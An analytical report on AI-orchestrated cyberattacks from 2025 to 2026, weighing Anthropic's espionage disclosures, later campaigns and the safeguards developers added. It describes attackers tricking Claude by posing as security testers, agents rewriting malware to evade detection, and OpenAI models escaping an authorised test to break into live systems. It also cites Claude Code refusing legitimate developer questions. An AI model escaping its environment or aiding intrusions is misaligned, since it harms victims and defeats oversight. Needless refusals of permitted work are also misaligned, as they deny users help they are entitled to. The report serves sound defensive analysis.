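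Claude probably issued most of the commands, given their speed and the kinds of error it made. The evidence for the figure of 80 to 90 per cent is much weaker, and even if the figure is accurate, it does not show how much the attackers gained from AI. Attacks in 2026 provided a further test of that.

### Was it the Chinese state?

Anthropic expressed high confidence in its attribution but published no evidence for it in the November report. The New York Times pointed this out in an article that also ran in The Star as *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). Klein and Graham later described some of the evidence, but Klein told CyberScoop that he could not reveal all of it.

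The best evidence concerns the network that the attackers used to hide their location. Klein said that the attackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers. This would be fairly strong evidence if outsiders could examine it, although hackers sometimes share or rent such networks.

Klein also said that the targets closely matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency. Without the targets' names, nobody else can judge how close the match was. Many intelligence agencies would be interested in large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and foreign governments.

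The attackers' schedule is weaker evidence. Graham testified that they followed the Chinese working day, including lunch breaks, and observed Chinese national holidays, though Klein mentioned only one holiday. CyberScoop called this sort of detail circumstantial. Taiwan, Singapore and Western Australia share Beijing's time zone, and a careful impostor could keep Chinese office hours. The holidays are also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's dates. Anthropic discovered the campaign in mid-September 2025 and banned accounts over the next ten days, so it should have finished before China's autumn public holiday began on 1 October. The logs may cover an earlier period when the group was preparing its attacks, or Anthropic may have meant a lesser holiday.

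China denied involvement. Foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said that he was not familiar with the specifics, that the accusation was groundless and that China opposes hacking (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*, 2025). The Chinese embassy in Washington told The Wall Street Journal that tracing cyberattacks is complex, and accused the United States of using cybersecurity to smear China. These denials are barely evidence either way, because China regularly rejects hacking accusations and would have rejected this one whether or not it was true.

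American officials repeated the attribution without adding independent confirmation. In its letter inviting Anthropic to testify, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, citing Anthropic's report.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, asked why Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose developer was watching for abuse. She told CyberScoop that she would have built something in-house, and suggested that the group had wanted Anthropic to catch it, as a message to the US government. The Grugq, a well-known security researcher, asked why China's hackers needed Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI. Raz and colleagues had avoided commercial models partly because a provider would probably have suspended their accounts.

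Graham said the group probably chose Claude because it was good at coding and at working as an agent. This seems more likely than Saade's theory, since hackers who wanted publicity would not have needed a concealed network and many separate accounts. Attackers also seem to use whatever model works, regardless of where it comes from. Other hackers with suspected links to China were using monitored American models in 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published eight days before Anthropic's announcement, described one who used Google's Gemini model for help at several stages of an intrusion. Russian military hackers were using Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, against Ukraine.

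A professional group with links to China is the most plausible culprit, but the claim of state sponsorship depends on evidence that Anthropic has kept private. The attribution matters less than the other claims for judging whether the campaign was a warning, because if Claude could do this work for Chinese spies, it could do it for someone else.

### Was it a change in kind?

Anthropic wrote in its blog post that "a fundamental change has occurred in cybersecurity". *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* quotes Beaumont as saying that the attackers "aren't inventing something new here". Graham's testimony made clear that the two sides agree on technique, but they disagree about whether a model running familiar tools and deciding what to try next is a fundamental change.

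Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, told Live Science that the attacks themselves were "trivial and not scary", but that critics who dismissed them were missing the importance of AI doing most of the coordination. Mitrokotsa thought that existing frameworks and scripts could achieve similar efficiency. James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute took a middle position in The Star, saying that the work was becoming more automated but still depended on people for key parts.

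Some critics doubted that attackers needed AI. Daniel Card, a cybersecurity professional, complained that most organisations cannot enforce good passwords or patch the servers they know about, and that hackers still wreck them with simple scripts. He is probably right about the average victim. But a model can adapt when a target responds in a way that a script's programmer didn't anticipate. This makes AI most useful against targets that differ from one another, and the espionage group was attacking about 30 such targets at once.

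Reports by other companies suggest that Anthropic's claim is partly right. Google found state-sponsored hackers from China, Iran and North Korea using Gemini at every stage of their operations, but mostly to be more productive rather than to do anything new. The one novelty it reported was malicious software that consults a language model while it runs. Google listed five programs of this or a related kind, three of which it had seen in real operations and two of which it classed as experimental. One of the experimental programs, PROMPTLOCK, closely matches the New York University prototype, so it is probably a laboratory project. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which covers the last quarter of 2025, still mainly described productivity gains in reconnaissance, deception and writing malicious software.

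OpenAI's misuse report of October 2025 was even more modest. The Stack quoted it as describing attackers who used OpenAI's models to write basic software for controlling infected machines, at a low to middling level of development. Volexity's report is useful because the company investigates attacks and does not sell the model involved. Volexity concluded with high confidence that a China-linked group was using language models, based on the pace and variety of the group's campaigns and some nonsensical decisions, but warned that no single piece of evidence could prove the use of AI. Volexity's president told The Wall Street Journal that the hackers had used models to choose targets, write deceptive emails and create malicious software.

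None of this work bears on whether the break-ins that Anthropic described took place. Its bearing on the other claims is uneven.

| Evidence from 2025 | AI did most of the tactical work | A Chinese state group was responsible | The campaign was a change in kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | Weak support: AI assisted human hackers at every stage | Indirect support: other China-linked hackers used an American model | Mixed: mostly productivity gains, with some new kinds of malicious software |
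| OpenAI's October report | Little support: models wrote basic components | Indirect support, as with Google | Little support |
| Volexity's October report | Partial support: AI automated several tasks in a separate campaign | Indirect support: China-linked hackers were already automating with AI | Little support: no sign of a model running whole intrusions |
| Raz and colleagues | Support for feasibility, but only after a break-in | None | Some support: a model ran a sequence of steps unaided in a laboratory |

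The espionage campaign ran on Claude, so Google and OpenAI could easily have missed it, and their reports are only weak evidence against Anthropic's account. But they suggest that the campaign was far from typical of how attackers used AI in 2025. It is best understood as an early case of a new way of organising attacks, using methods that defenders already knew.

### What Anthropic stood to gain

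Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, called for tougher AI regulation in response to the announcement, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told Murphy that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. LeCun accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. LeCun also had an interest in the matter, because Meta had released many such models.

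A month before the espionage report, David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, had already accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, Bloomberg). He was responding to a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder. People who already distrusted the company's motives could therefore treat the new report as more fear-mongering without examining its evidence.

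Anthropic had something to gain. A story in which Claude does the work of ten hackers also advertises Claude's abilities, and Card called the whole thing "a marketing stunt". After the August disclosure, Constellation Research's *Anthropic* (2025) judged that the company's openness was winning it credibility with business customers. At the December hearing, Graham used the case to argue for government testing of models, more sharing of threat intelligence and giving defenders access to AI. None of these requests singled out open-weight models. He also argued for keeping advanced chips away from China, which is a more persuasive argument if the attackers worked for the Chinese state.

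Anthropic also risked losing customers by admitting that attackers had fooled its model and used its product to steal data from governments and major companies before it stopped them. It volunteered facts that made the story less impressive, including the invented credentials and the large number of failures.

Anthropic's record is a reason for some caution. The Stack recalled that in 2024 Jason Clinton, then the company's chief information security officer, claimed in a post that a Claude model could find complex security flaws with trivial prompting. The security researcher Sean Heelan pointed out that the model appeared to have made up both the flaw and the fix in Clinton's example. Clinton replied that he had written the post for a broad, non-expert audience.

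Anthropic's self-interest is little help in judging whether the campaign happened, because the company could have had the same motives for publishing a true story. It is more useful for deciding which claims to discount. Anthropic had little room to exaggerate facts that victims and officials could check, but much more in choosing how to calculate a percentage or whether to call an event "fundamental".

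### How the figures changed in the retelling

CyberScoop distorted the results most seriously when it mistakenly turned 30 targets into at least 30 breaches, multiplying the successes by at least seven. The text of The Record's *Chinese state hackers used Anthropic AI systems in dozens of attacks* accurately gave about 30 targets and several breaches, but the headline could easily have led readers to imagine dozens of victims. Help Net Security's headline, *Chinese cyber spies used Claude AI to automate 90% of their attack*, gave only the top of Anthropic's range. Tentler's objection started from the same 90 per cent figure.

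The news site heise online understated the harm when it wrote that the attack was ultimately prevented, although Anthropic had confirmed that several intrusions succeeded. A Bloomberg reporter asked Lin about a campaign against Anthropic itself, but the company was the supplier of the tool, not the victim.

Congress also heard a version of the story in which humans played a smaller role. Josh Brecheen, the Oklahoma Republican who chaired one of the two subcommittees at the December hearing, said the attack had shown that complex campaigns could run with "little to no human interaction". Graham wrote in a statement for the same hearing that the attack "still fundamentally required a human operator".

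## Did attacks in 2026 bear the reports out?

Anthropic predicted in its 2025 reports that attacks run largely by AI would become more common and spread to less skilled people. They did become more common. In 2026 spies, criminals and at least one lone activist used AI agents to break into organisations, and by the autumn anyone could download a free program that did much of what the Chinese espionage group had needed its own framework to do. The prediction about skill was only partly right. People with modest skills attacked far more targets than they could have managed alone, but skilled attackers got much more out of the same models. Nearly all the known harm is stolen data, and there is no evidence that any of the attacks below cut off power, water or hospital care.

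### A year of banned accounts

Anthropic has the largest set of cases. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers chose these from a larger group because investigators knew enough about each to match its activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. Four in five of the 832 had misused Claude Code.

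The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up points for the threat the attacker posed, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second.

The study also found a shift towards the later stages of an intrusion. From the first half of the year to the second, searches for user accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9 per cent and automated data theft rose by 6.2 per cent, while malware and tool development fell by 12 per cent and phishing by 8.6 per cent. These changes are small, and most attackers still used Claude mainly to prepare. Over the whole year, 67 per cent used it to help with malicious software, but only 54 of the 832 accounts, or 6.5 per cent, used it for lateral movement.

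The risk scores rose a lot even though the attackers' methods changed little. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year. One possible explanation is that Claude improved. The score includes the model's contribution, so it could have risen because the same request produced more dangerous help by early 2026. Guru and colleagues acknowledge another possibility, that Anthropic got better at detecting serious attackers.

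A sample of banned accounts cannot show how common AI-assisted attacks are, because it leaves out users of other models, attackers Anthropic failed to catch, and banned users it knew little about. The most careful attackers are probably under-represented. The score measures how worrying an account's activity was, and the researchers warn that it does not predict whether an attack would succeed.

The study is also less useful than it looks for testing whether the espionage group's way of working spread. That group received the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It differed from them in how it chained the techniques together. The MITRE catalogue has no entry for an AI running a whole attack, so evidence of that has to come from individual cases.

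### A state, a gang and an activist

In September 2026 Anthropic described several cyber operations it had disrupted since December 2025. It chose them because they were notable, so they aren't typical. But they show how differently a state, a criminal group and one activist used the same models.

GTG-20006 was a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic linked to Midnight Blizzard, a group of state hackers. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies and drone companies. The operators took email records from at least eight organisations and copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components. They stole the full software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built. They also took more than 300,000 national identity records from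 a government technology authority in North Africa.

The Russian group's AI agents checked whether security products had recognised its malware and, if so, rewrote it until it escaped detection. Normally, once defenders learn to recognise a tool, the attacker has to take time to make another. Anthropic argued that attackers could now, "at least in theory", make the replacement faster than defenders could respond. People still chose each target, and otherwise stepped in mainly to refine the instructions for the automated work. In July, Microsoft had independently described one of the group's methods, which used hotel Wi-Fi to reach travellers' devices.

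The criminal cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. One affiliate used software to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that programmers had left inside. The criminals took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, from one technology provider and put it on a public website to press for a ransom. They also reached an airline's systems holding tens of millions of passenger records, though Anthropic did not report how many they copied.

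They also attacked companies that supply software to other businesses. Through one such company, an affiliate took data belonging to about 200 of the company's customers, then collected login tokens for more than 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of that work. The people gave the AI general goals, often without understanding the systems they had entered, and decided for themselves how to make money from the results.

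GTG-50029 was a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) who worked alone in the spring of 2026. The targets were European political parties, media organisations and think tanks, along with companies that supplied their software. The hacktivist breached at least 14 of the 42 targets that Anthropic tracked, or at least a third, whereas the Chinese group in the 2025 espionage case had breached at most four of about 30. The hacktivist's targets were probably easier, since a political party seldom has the defences of a large technology company.

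The hacktivist took details of party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages and about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. With Claude's help, the hacktivist combined this material with tens of millions of rows from older breaches and built a dark web search engine where visitors could search by name for people linked to a political movement. The hacktivist chose the targets and managed a set of AI agents, which did much of the searching and checking. The campaign ran for a month on stolen API keys, the credentials that programs use to reach a paid AI service, so other customers paid for the usage and the activity appeared to be theirs.

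Autonomy did not determine how much harm these operations caused. Anthropic counted the ShinyHunters and hacktivist cases among the most autonomous, with agents working for hours or days with little supervision. But in several of the most serious break-ins it found, a person directed every step.

All the cyber cases involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos-class models, which it said had safeguards that greatly reduced their ability to do such work. The attackers therefore did this damage with models much weaker than the best available, and we can infer little from these cases about what someone could do with a stronger one.

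### What other investigators found

In 2025 the public had to rely on Anthropic's reading of its own records. In 2026 other companies recovered files that attackers had left on servers, and these files are much better independent evidence that AI was running parts of real intrusions.

Between December 2025 and mid-February 2026, attackers breached nine Mexican government agencies using Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. According to Live Science, the security company Gambit Security attributed the campaign to a small group. Gambit counted 195 million identities and tax records among the stolen data, as well as 15.5 million vehicle registrations. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the 195 million records cannot each belong to a different resident.

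Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, examined one part of the campaign, an intrusion at a water and drainage utility serving Monterrey. Its report, *AI in the Breach*, draws on more than 350 recovered files, most of them attack programs written by AI. One program, written entirely by Claude, ran to 17,000 lines. Dragos estimated that AI had reduced days or weeks of programming to hours.

While surveying the utility's office network, Claude noticed a server that connected to the industrial control systems. The attacker had shown no earlier interest in such systems, but Claude judged the server a valuable target, researched it and tried a long list of likely passwords. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker had reached the equipment that runs the water supply. It is somewhat reassuring that password protection was enough to stop the attempt, but worrying that the idea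 came from Claude. Of all the cases here, this one came closest to the kind of larger harm that the 2025 disclosures might have warned about.

The attackers may have continued after Gambit published its findings. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, linked them to a cluster of activity whose operators were still setting up new infrastructure in June 2026.

In the same month, the security company Hunt.io found a server in Hong Kong on which attackers had left 2,431 files open to the internet. Its report, *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek to Target Government* (2026), traced 13 related servers and found attack notes in Simplified Chinese. The attackers had scanned more than 5,890 government machines in ten countries, but Hunt.io described only a handful of break-ins. The targets broken into included a Thai government system, an Afghan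 government application for citizens' complaints and two Taiwanese companies. In the United States, Hunt.io found only scanning and unfinished copies of two local government websites.

Hunt.io's logs show that Claude Code carried out the commands while a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek did the reasoning. Anthropic could easily have missed this arrangement. People can connect Claude Code to other companies' models, and if the attackers did so here, Anthropic may have seen little or none of the conversation, and its study of banned accounts would not include people who work this way. In September Hunt.io published *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026), about a separate campaign, with different servers and targets, that also used commercial models to help carry out the attack.

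An attack on Taiwan's government in early July relied even less on the leading American models. Dream, an Israeli security company, found the attackers' archive of nearly 1,400 files. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* reported that the attackers had used open-source models and two free agent programs, Hermes and OpenClaw. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* gives Dream's figures. Over about four days, the system ran 12 waves of attacks with up to eight agents at once, mapped 21 connected government systems, cracked 85 employee accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records. On 13 August, Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack without blaming any state, according to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*.

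As in 2025, some coverage made the attack sound bigger than it was. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* reported that the attack went on to hit Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies, but CyberScoop quoted Dream as saying that the system was "scanning them all in parallel" for weaknesses. Dream also noted that people had done a lot of work to tune the agents and their decision-making before the attack, as in the 2025 espionage campaign.

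### A framework that anyone could download

A few months later, attackers could do much of that preparatory work with a free tool. On 13 November 2026 the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, a program for testing computer defences that attackers had been misusing since at least August. A user describes a goal in words and AI agents turn it into commands (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). ARTEX works with almost any language model. The attackers' installations that investigators examined most often used Chinese models, especially cheap ones from DeepSeek.

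The FBI said in its alert, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), that some intrusions had gone from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours, and that ARTEX let people with "minimal technical expertise" attack several targets at once. The FBI based parts of the alert on research by security companies, so it isn't entirely independent evidence. Amazon obtained unusually direct evidence. Moses, its chief information security officer, said that from 3 October to 5 November the company's decoy computers captured requests from ARTEX agents that contained the agents' working memory from live campaigns.

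The developer, whom Greig's article identifies as a Chinese security engineer, denied responsibility for the crimes and took the program down in October, but people had already made copies. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 (90 per cent) first appeared after the takedown. Some panels belonged to researchers and professional testers, so the count shows how widely the tool spread, not how many criminals used it.

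On 5 December the FBI published a broader notice. It recommended containing attacks automatically and having people approve payments, according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026). According to ThreatRoundup's summary of the notice, people were still choosing the targets and supervising the attacks.

### Did less skilled attackers benefit?

The clearest example of a weak attacker achieving a lot comes from early 2026. Between 11 January and 18 February, a Russian-speaking attacker used several commercial AI services to get into more than 600 FortiGate devices, which guard the edge of office networks, in over 55 countries. Security Boulevard's *Attacker Breached 600 FortiGate Appliances in AI-Assisted Campaign* (2026) reported that Amazon's investigators did not see the attacker exploit any flaw in the devices. According to The Hacker News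 (2026), Moses judged that this was probably one person or a small group seeking money, working at a scale that would once have required a larger and more skilled team.

AI helped the same hackers attack on a large scale, but it helped them very little with anything difficult. Amazon's report, as quoted by Carrier Management (2026), said that once inside a network they "largely failed" at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks. They moved on when they met better defences.

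Cisco Talos, a security research group, reached a similar conclusion by collecting the logs that AI coding tools had left on attackers' computers. In one case, a person who seemed to know little about programming got a model to build software to flood websites with traffic, and apparently controlled nearly 2,000 hacked Android televisions. But the attacker had to keep persuading the model to fix faults they could not fix themselves. Another operator, an experienced bulk emailer with limited programming skill, had AI build an entire mailing system and then spent much of the time asking it to repair problems its earlier changes had caused. Skilled attackers, by contrast, built powerful platforms and found multiple previously unknown flaws.

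Talos could study only people careless enough to leave their logs behind, so its sample probably overrepresents amateurs. Its evidence is therefore fairly useful for judging what amateurs can do, but less reliable for judging how good the best attackers are.

Guru and colleagues found a weaker link between skill and danger. Among the banned accounts, technical sophistication had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, so it explained about 8 per cent of the variation in that score. This doesn't necessarily contradict Talos. The researchers scored what people tried to do with Claude as well as what they achieved, and excluded accounts with too little activity to analyse, which may have included many beginners who soon gave up.

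The FBI's phrase about minimal expertise is best read in the same way. ARTEX makes it easy to start an attack on many targets, and an attacker who tries hundreds of organisations will find a few with poor defences. Getting a novice through a well-defended network is much harder. Several attackers in Anthropic's September report were not novices. Two members of a Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, were computing undergraduates, and one of them had interned at a security company.

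### Faster versions of old attacks

*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, makes the best-argued case that people were overreacting. Published after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, it argues that AI mostly makes known methods faster and cheaper, that moderately skilled groups gain the most, and that autonomous attacks remain "largely aspirational". Beginners gain less because they can't recognise a model's mistakes, and elite state hackers gain less because they could already do most of what AI offers.

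CSIS treated the Mexican breach as more representative than Anthropic's 2025 espionage case, because a capable operator had directed every stage. The security company CrowdStrike had reported an 89 per cent rise in attacks by AI-enabled adversaries from 2024 to 2025, but CSIS pointed out that most of those attacks used existing methods. Hackers who adopt AI for some of their work can also push the count up without attacking more often.

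Later evidence about methods mostly supports CSIS. Anthropic wrote in September that the attacks in its report were "familiar" and that none depended on an entirely new technique. Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck told TechRadar that the agents in Taiwan had "invented nothing new". The agents got in through exposed systems, faulty login checks and predictable passwords. The attackers also had the AI look for unknown flaws, but it found none that worked against the live systems.

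CSIS's claim that AI was not producing zero-days at scale has held up less well. A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. GTG-10007 ran a research programme in which Claude examined security products and network devices around the clock, wrote attack code and tested it on laboratory copies. One part of it produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. The lone hacktivist attacked at least four victims through a previously undocumented flaw in website software that Claude had helped to exploit. Anthropic did not report how many of GTG-10007's findings would work outside a laboratory, so this is some way from a large increase in new attacks. But a few students and their colleagues were doing work that had previously been scarce and expensive.

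Autonomous attacks were probably rare in the spring, as CSIS said, but they became more common soon afterwards. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) had already found several criminal operations that used Claude Code throughout campaigns lasting weeks. The attack on Taiwan and the spread of ARTEX followed. Moses, quoted by Greig, concluded in November that such frameworks had "progressed from experimental use" to sustained operations with little human intervention.

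Whether any of these attacks was fully autonomous depends on the definition. AI agents carried out long stretches of several intrusions without help, but a person chose the target in every criminal and espionage case. The clearest exception, described by Talos, had no human attacker and involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's models were taking an authorised test with relaxed safeguards when they escaped the test environment, found and combined real flaws, and broke into live systems to reach their objective. Although this was not misuse, it removes most of the doubt about whether models can run an attack by themselves.

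CSIS and its critics agree on more than it seems. CSIS accepts that defenders will have less time, and recommends faster patching and networks in which one failure does not expose everything. Its critics can accept that the methods are old. The two sides disagree about how much speed matters, which I expect depends on the defender. A company that takes a day to investigate an alarm can stop an intrusion that takes a week but not one that takes three hours, even if the attacker uses the same methods in both.

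### How much damage did the attacks do?

Most published figures are counts of targets, accounts or installations. Fewer measure harm directly, and nearly all of those are amounts of stolen data.

| Attack | Measured harm | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Mexican government agencies | Nine agencies breached; 195 million identities and tax records taken, by Gambit's count | How many separate people the records cover |
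| FortiGate devices | More than 600 devices compromised | What the attacker gained from most of them |
| Russian espionage (GTG-20006) | Email from at least eight organisations; more than 300,000 identity records | Any military use of the stolen drone technology |
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | More than a terabyte from one company; data from about 200 customers of another | Whether the victims paid |
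| Hacktivist (GTG-50029) | At least 14 organisations breached; an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes taken | What happened to the people listed on the search site |
| Taiwan's government | 85 accounts cracked; more than 2,500 personnel records taken | Any breach of the nuclear safety agency or energy companies |
| South Korean financial institutions, using ARTEX | Personal information of about 67,000 people taken | Financial losses |

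The FBI also reported that attackers using ARTEX tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customer systems after a compromise affecting customers of the software company ConnectWise. It did not report how many attempts succeeded. American agencies have published even less about other victims. The FBI's December notice named none and gave no count of incidents. ThreatRoundup, however, reported that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had responded to incidents at federal, state and local bodies and at operators of critical infrastructure.

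Hardly anyone has reported how much money the victims lost. In one of Anthropic's September cases, a Russian-speaking criminal stole about 26 gigabytes of data and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it, several times the largest demands in the 2025 extortion case. Anthropic did not report any payment.

It is also hard to tell how much of this harm AI caused. ShinyHunters was stealing data on a large scale before it had AI agents, and Russian spies would have gone after Ukrainian drone makers anyway. AI more likely made a large difference for the hacktivist and the FortiGate attacker, who had little or no help from other people, but even in those cases the size of the effect is based on investigators' judgement.

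People can also blame AI for too much. In the week of the FBI's first ARTEX alert, outages hit Microsoft 365, American banks and air traffic across the United States. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, reported that no evidence had emerged linking any of these outages to the tool.

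## What did AI developers change after the attacks?

Of the large AI developers, Anthropic has described the most changes. In 2025 it worked mainly on finding and banning attackers who were already using Claude. In April 2026 it began to block some cybersecurity requests before Claude could answer them, and in November it disclosed that it was holding back new models because its misuse filters were not good enough. The 2025 attacks prompted the first of these changes, but the later ones seem to be more a response to the growing abilities of Anthropic's models.

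### The first fixes

After the extortion case, Anthropic banned the criminal's accounts, gave technical indicators to the authorities and built a classifier, an automated screen that flags this kind of attack. The company also introduced a new detection method to find similar activity sooner. It is unclear whether this method was part of the automated monitoring that caught the espionage campaign soon afterwards.

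By November 2025, Anthropic had responded to the espionage case by banning the accounts, notifying the authorities and some of the affected organisations, and improving its cyber classifiers. It was still prototyping a system for detecting autonomous attacks early and developing better ways to investigate large, distributed operations. Early detection matters because the spies had time to steal data before Anthropic banned them.

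Seven months later, in June 2026, Guru and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had updated its classifiers to catch the most dangerous users and extended its probes, which look for signs of misuse in a model's internal activity. Anthropic was still developing signals for how an attack is organized, because the espionage group had stood out only for how it combined its techniques. These signals included long runs of steps without human input, or an AI deciding for itself where to go next inside a network. This is the clearest example of a 2025 attack changing how a developer looks for misuse.

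Anthropic also began sharing more technical details. Beaumont complained in November 2025 that the company had published no indicators of compromise. In September 2026, Anthropic named the malware the Russian espionage group had used and published indicators for other defenders to look for.

### Blocking requests before the model answers

Anthropic released its Opus 4.7 model on 16 April 2026 with classifiers that check users' requests and can stop banned or risky hacking work before Claude replies, according to the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026). According to the company's help page, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, Anthropic blocked activities that are almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware or copying out data in bulk, even for verified security workers. By default, it also blocked activities that help both attackers and defenders, such as exploiting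 a flaw to prove that it is real, but security workers could apply for an exemption.

Guru and colleagues wrote that their study of banned accounts, which included the espionage group, had informed safeguards such as real-time blocking. The timing suggests that Mythos, a model with much stronger hacking abilities, was another reason for the blocking. Anthropic had just announced Mythos and was limiting access to it through Project Glasswing, a scheme for securing critical software. Guru and colleagues wrote that studying Mythos before a wider release would let Anthropic design safeguards before attackers could misuse such a model.

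Anthropic later relied on the same kind of filter to sell its most powerful models widely. Anthropic said that Claude Fable and Claude Mythos share an underlying model, but that Fable has additional safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology. For most customers, only those safeguards prevent access to the model's full hacking abilities.

A filter that checks one request at a time can miss an attack spread over many harmless-looking ones. Anthropic had let some business customers choose zero data retention, under which it discards their prompts and replies after analysing them. Starting with Fable 5, it dropped this option for its most capable models and kept the data for 30 days, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Most regulated businesses had wanted zero data retention.

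Anthropic's compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, entered public beta on 24 November 2026. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that it flags misuse across many requests while the data stays in the customer's own cloud. Help Net Security pointed out that nobody at Anthropic reads this data, so customers need their own staff to review the alerts. Anthropic may also find it harder to spot one attacker working through several customers' accounts.

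### What defenders have to prove

In both 2025 cases the attackers told Claude that they were doing legitimate security testing. Under the exemption scheme, people who do such testing have to prove it. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated in October 2026, has three tiers of access:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
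| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, and writing the tools for them | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Two weeks, though reviews were taking longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only, up to 25 users | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Individuals may have to show a passport or similar document and take a live selfie. Anyone in the programme must normally let Anthropic retain their data. Extortion and physical damage remain prohibited in every tier.

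Most programmers need no approval, because Claude will still review their code and help them patch known flaws. The scheme is most burdensome for people whose job is to attack systems with permission. Freelance testers cannot get Red Team Access. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and supply evidence of recent client work. Approval initially covers only security work on the firm's own behalf, so the firm needs further approval for each service it offers to customers.

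Approved users can still run into blocks on legitimate work, and Anthropic admitted before the October update that it expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, described asking Claude Code about new settings for Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically as programmers manage their code. Claude Code refused and cited restrictions on cyber content. AppSec Santa got a similar refusal when it asked about a worm, a self-spreading malicious program, that was targeting Claude Code. Two complaints are not enough to show how common such refusals are, but neither request looks like an attempt to attack anyone.

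"Attackers have never waited for permission to use powerful AI," Mark Lambert of the security company ArmorCode told SecurityBrief. ArmorCode had obtained verified access and was promoting it, so Lambert had a reason to stress its value, but the verification process does mostly burden honest users. Verifying people's identities also doesn't show that they have good intentions. One of the students in GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking group that hunted for zero-days in 2026, had interned at a security company.

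### What other developers did

OpenAI set up a similar scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Verified users face fewer obstacles, but OpenAI still prohibits them from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and testing systems destructively or without authorisation. It also committed $10 million in credits to teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. OpenAI said these measures were meant to reduce friction for defenders while preventing abuse. There is little sign that the attacks on Anthropic's platform prompted them.

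The two companies handled customers' data differently. OpenAI promised not to log prompts and replies for approved business customers, even on its most capable models. It also previewed a system for spotting misuse across many requests without reading them.

Eight days before Anthropic published its November report on the espionage campaign, Google said in its own threat report that it had disabled attackers' accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its classifiers and the Gemini model. Those changes came from the same sort of investigation as Anthropic's report, but they cannot have been a response to it.

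Makers of open-weight models have fewer options. They can train a model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it, but they cannot watch how people use a downloaded copy, ban those people or take the copy back. Hackers used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in several of the 2026 attacks. There is little public evidence that DeepSeek or the other main open-weight developers changed anything because of the 2025 cases.

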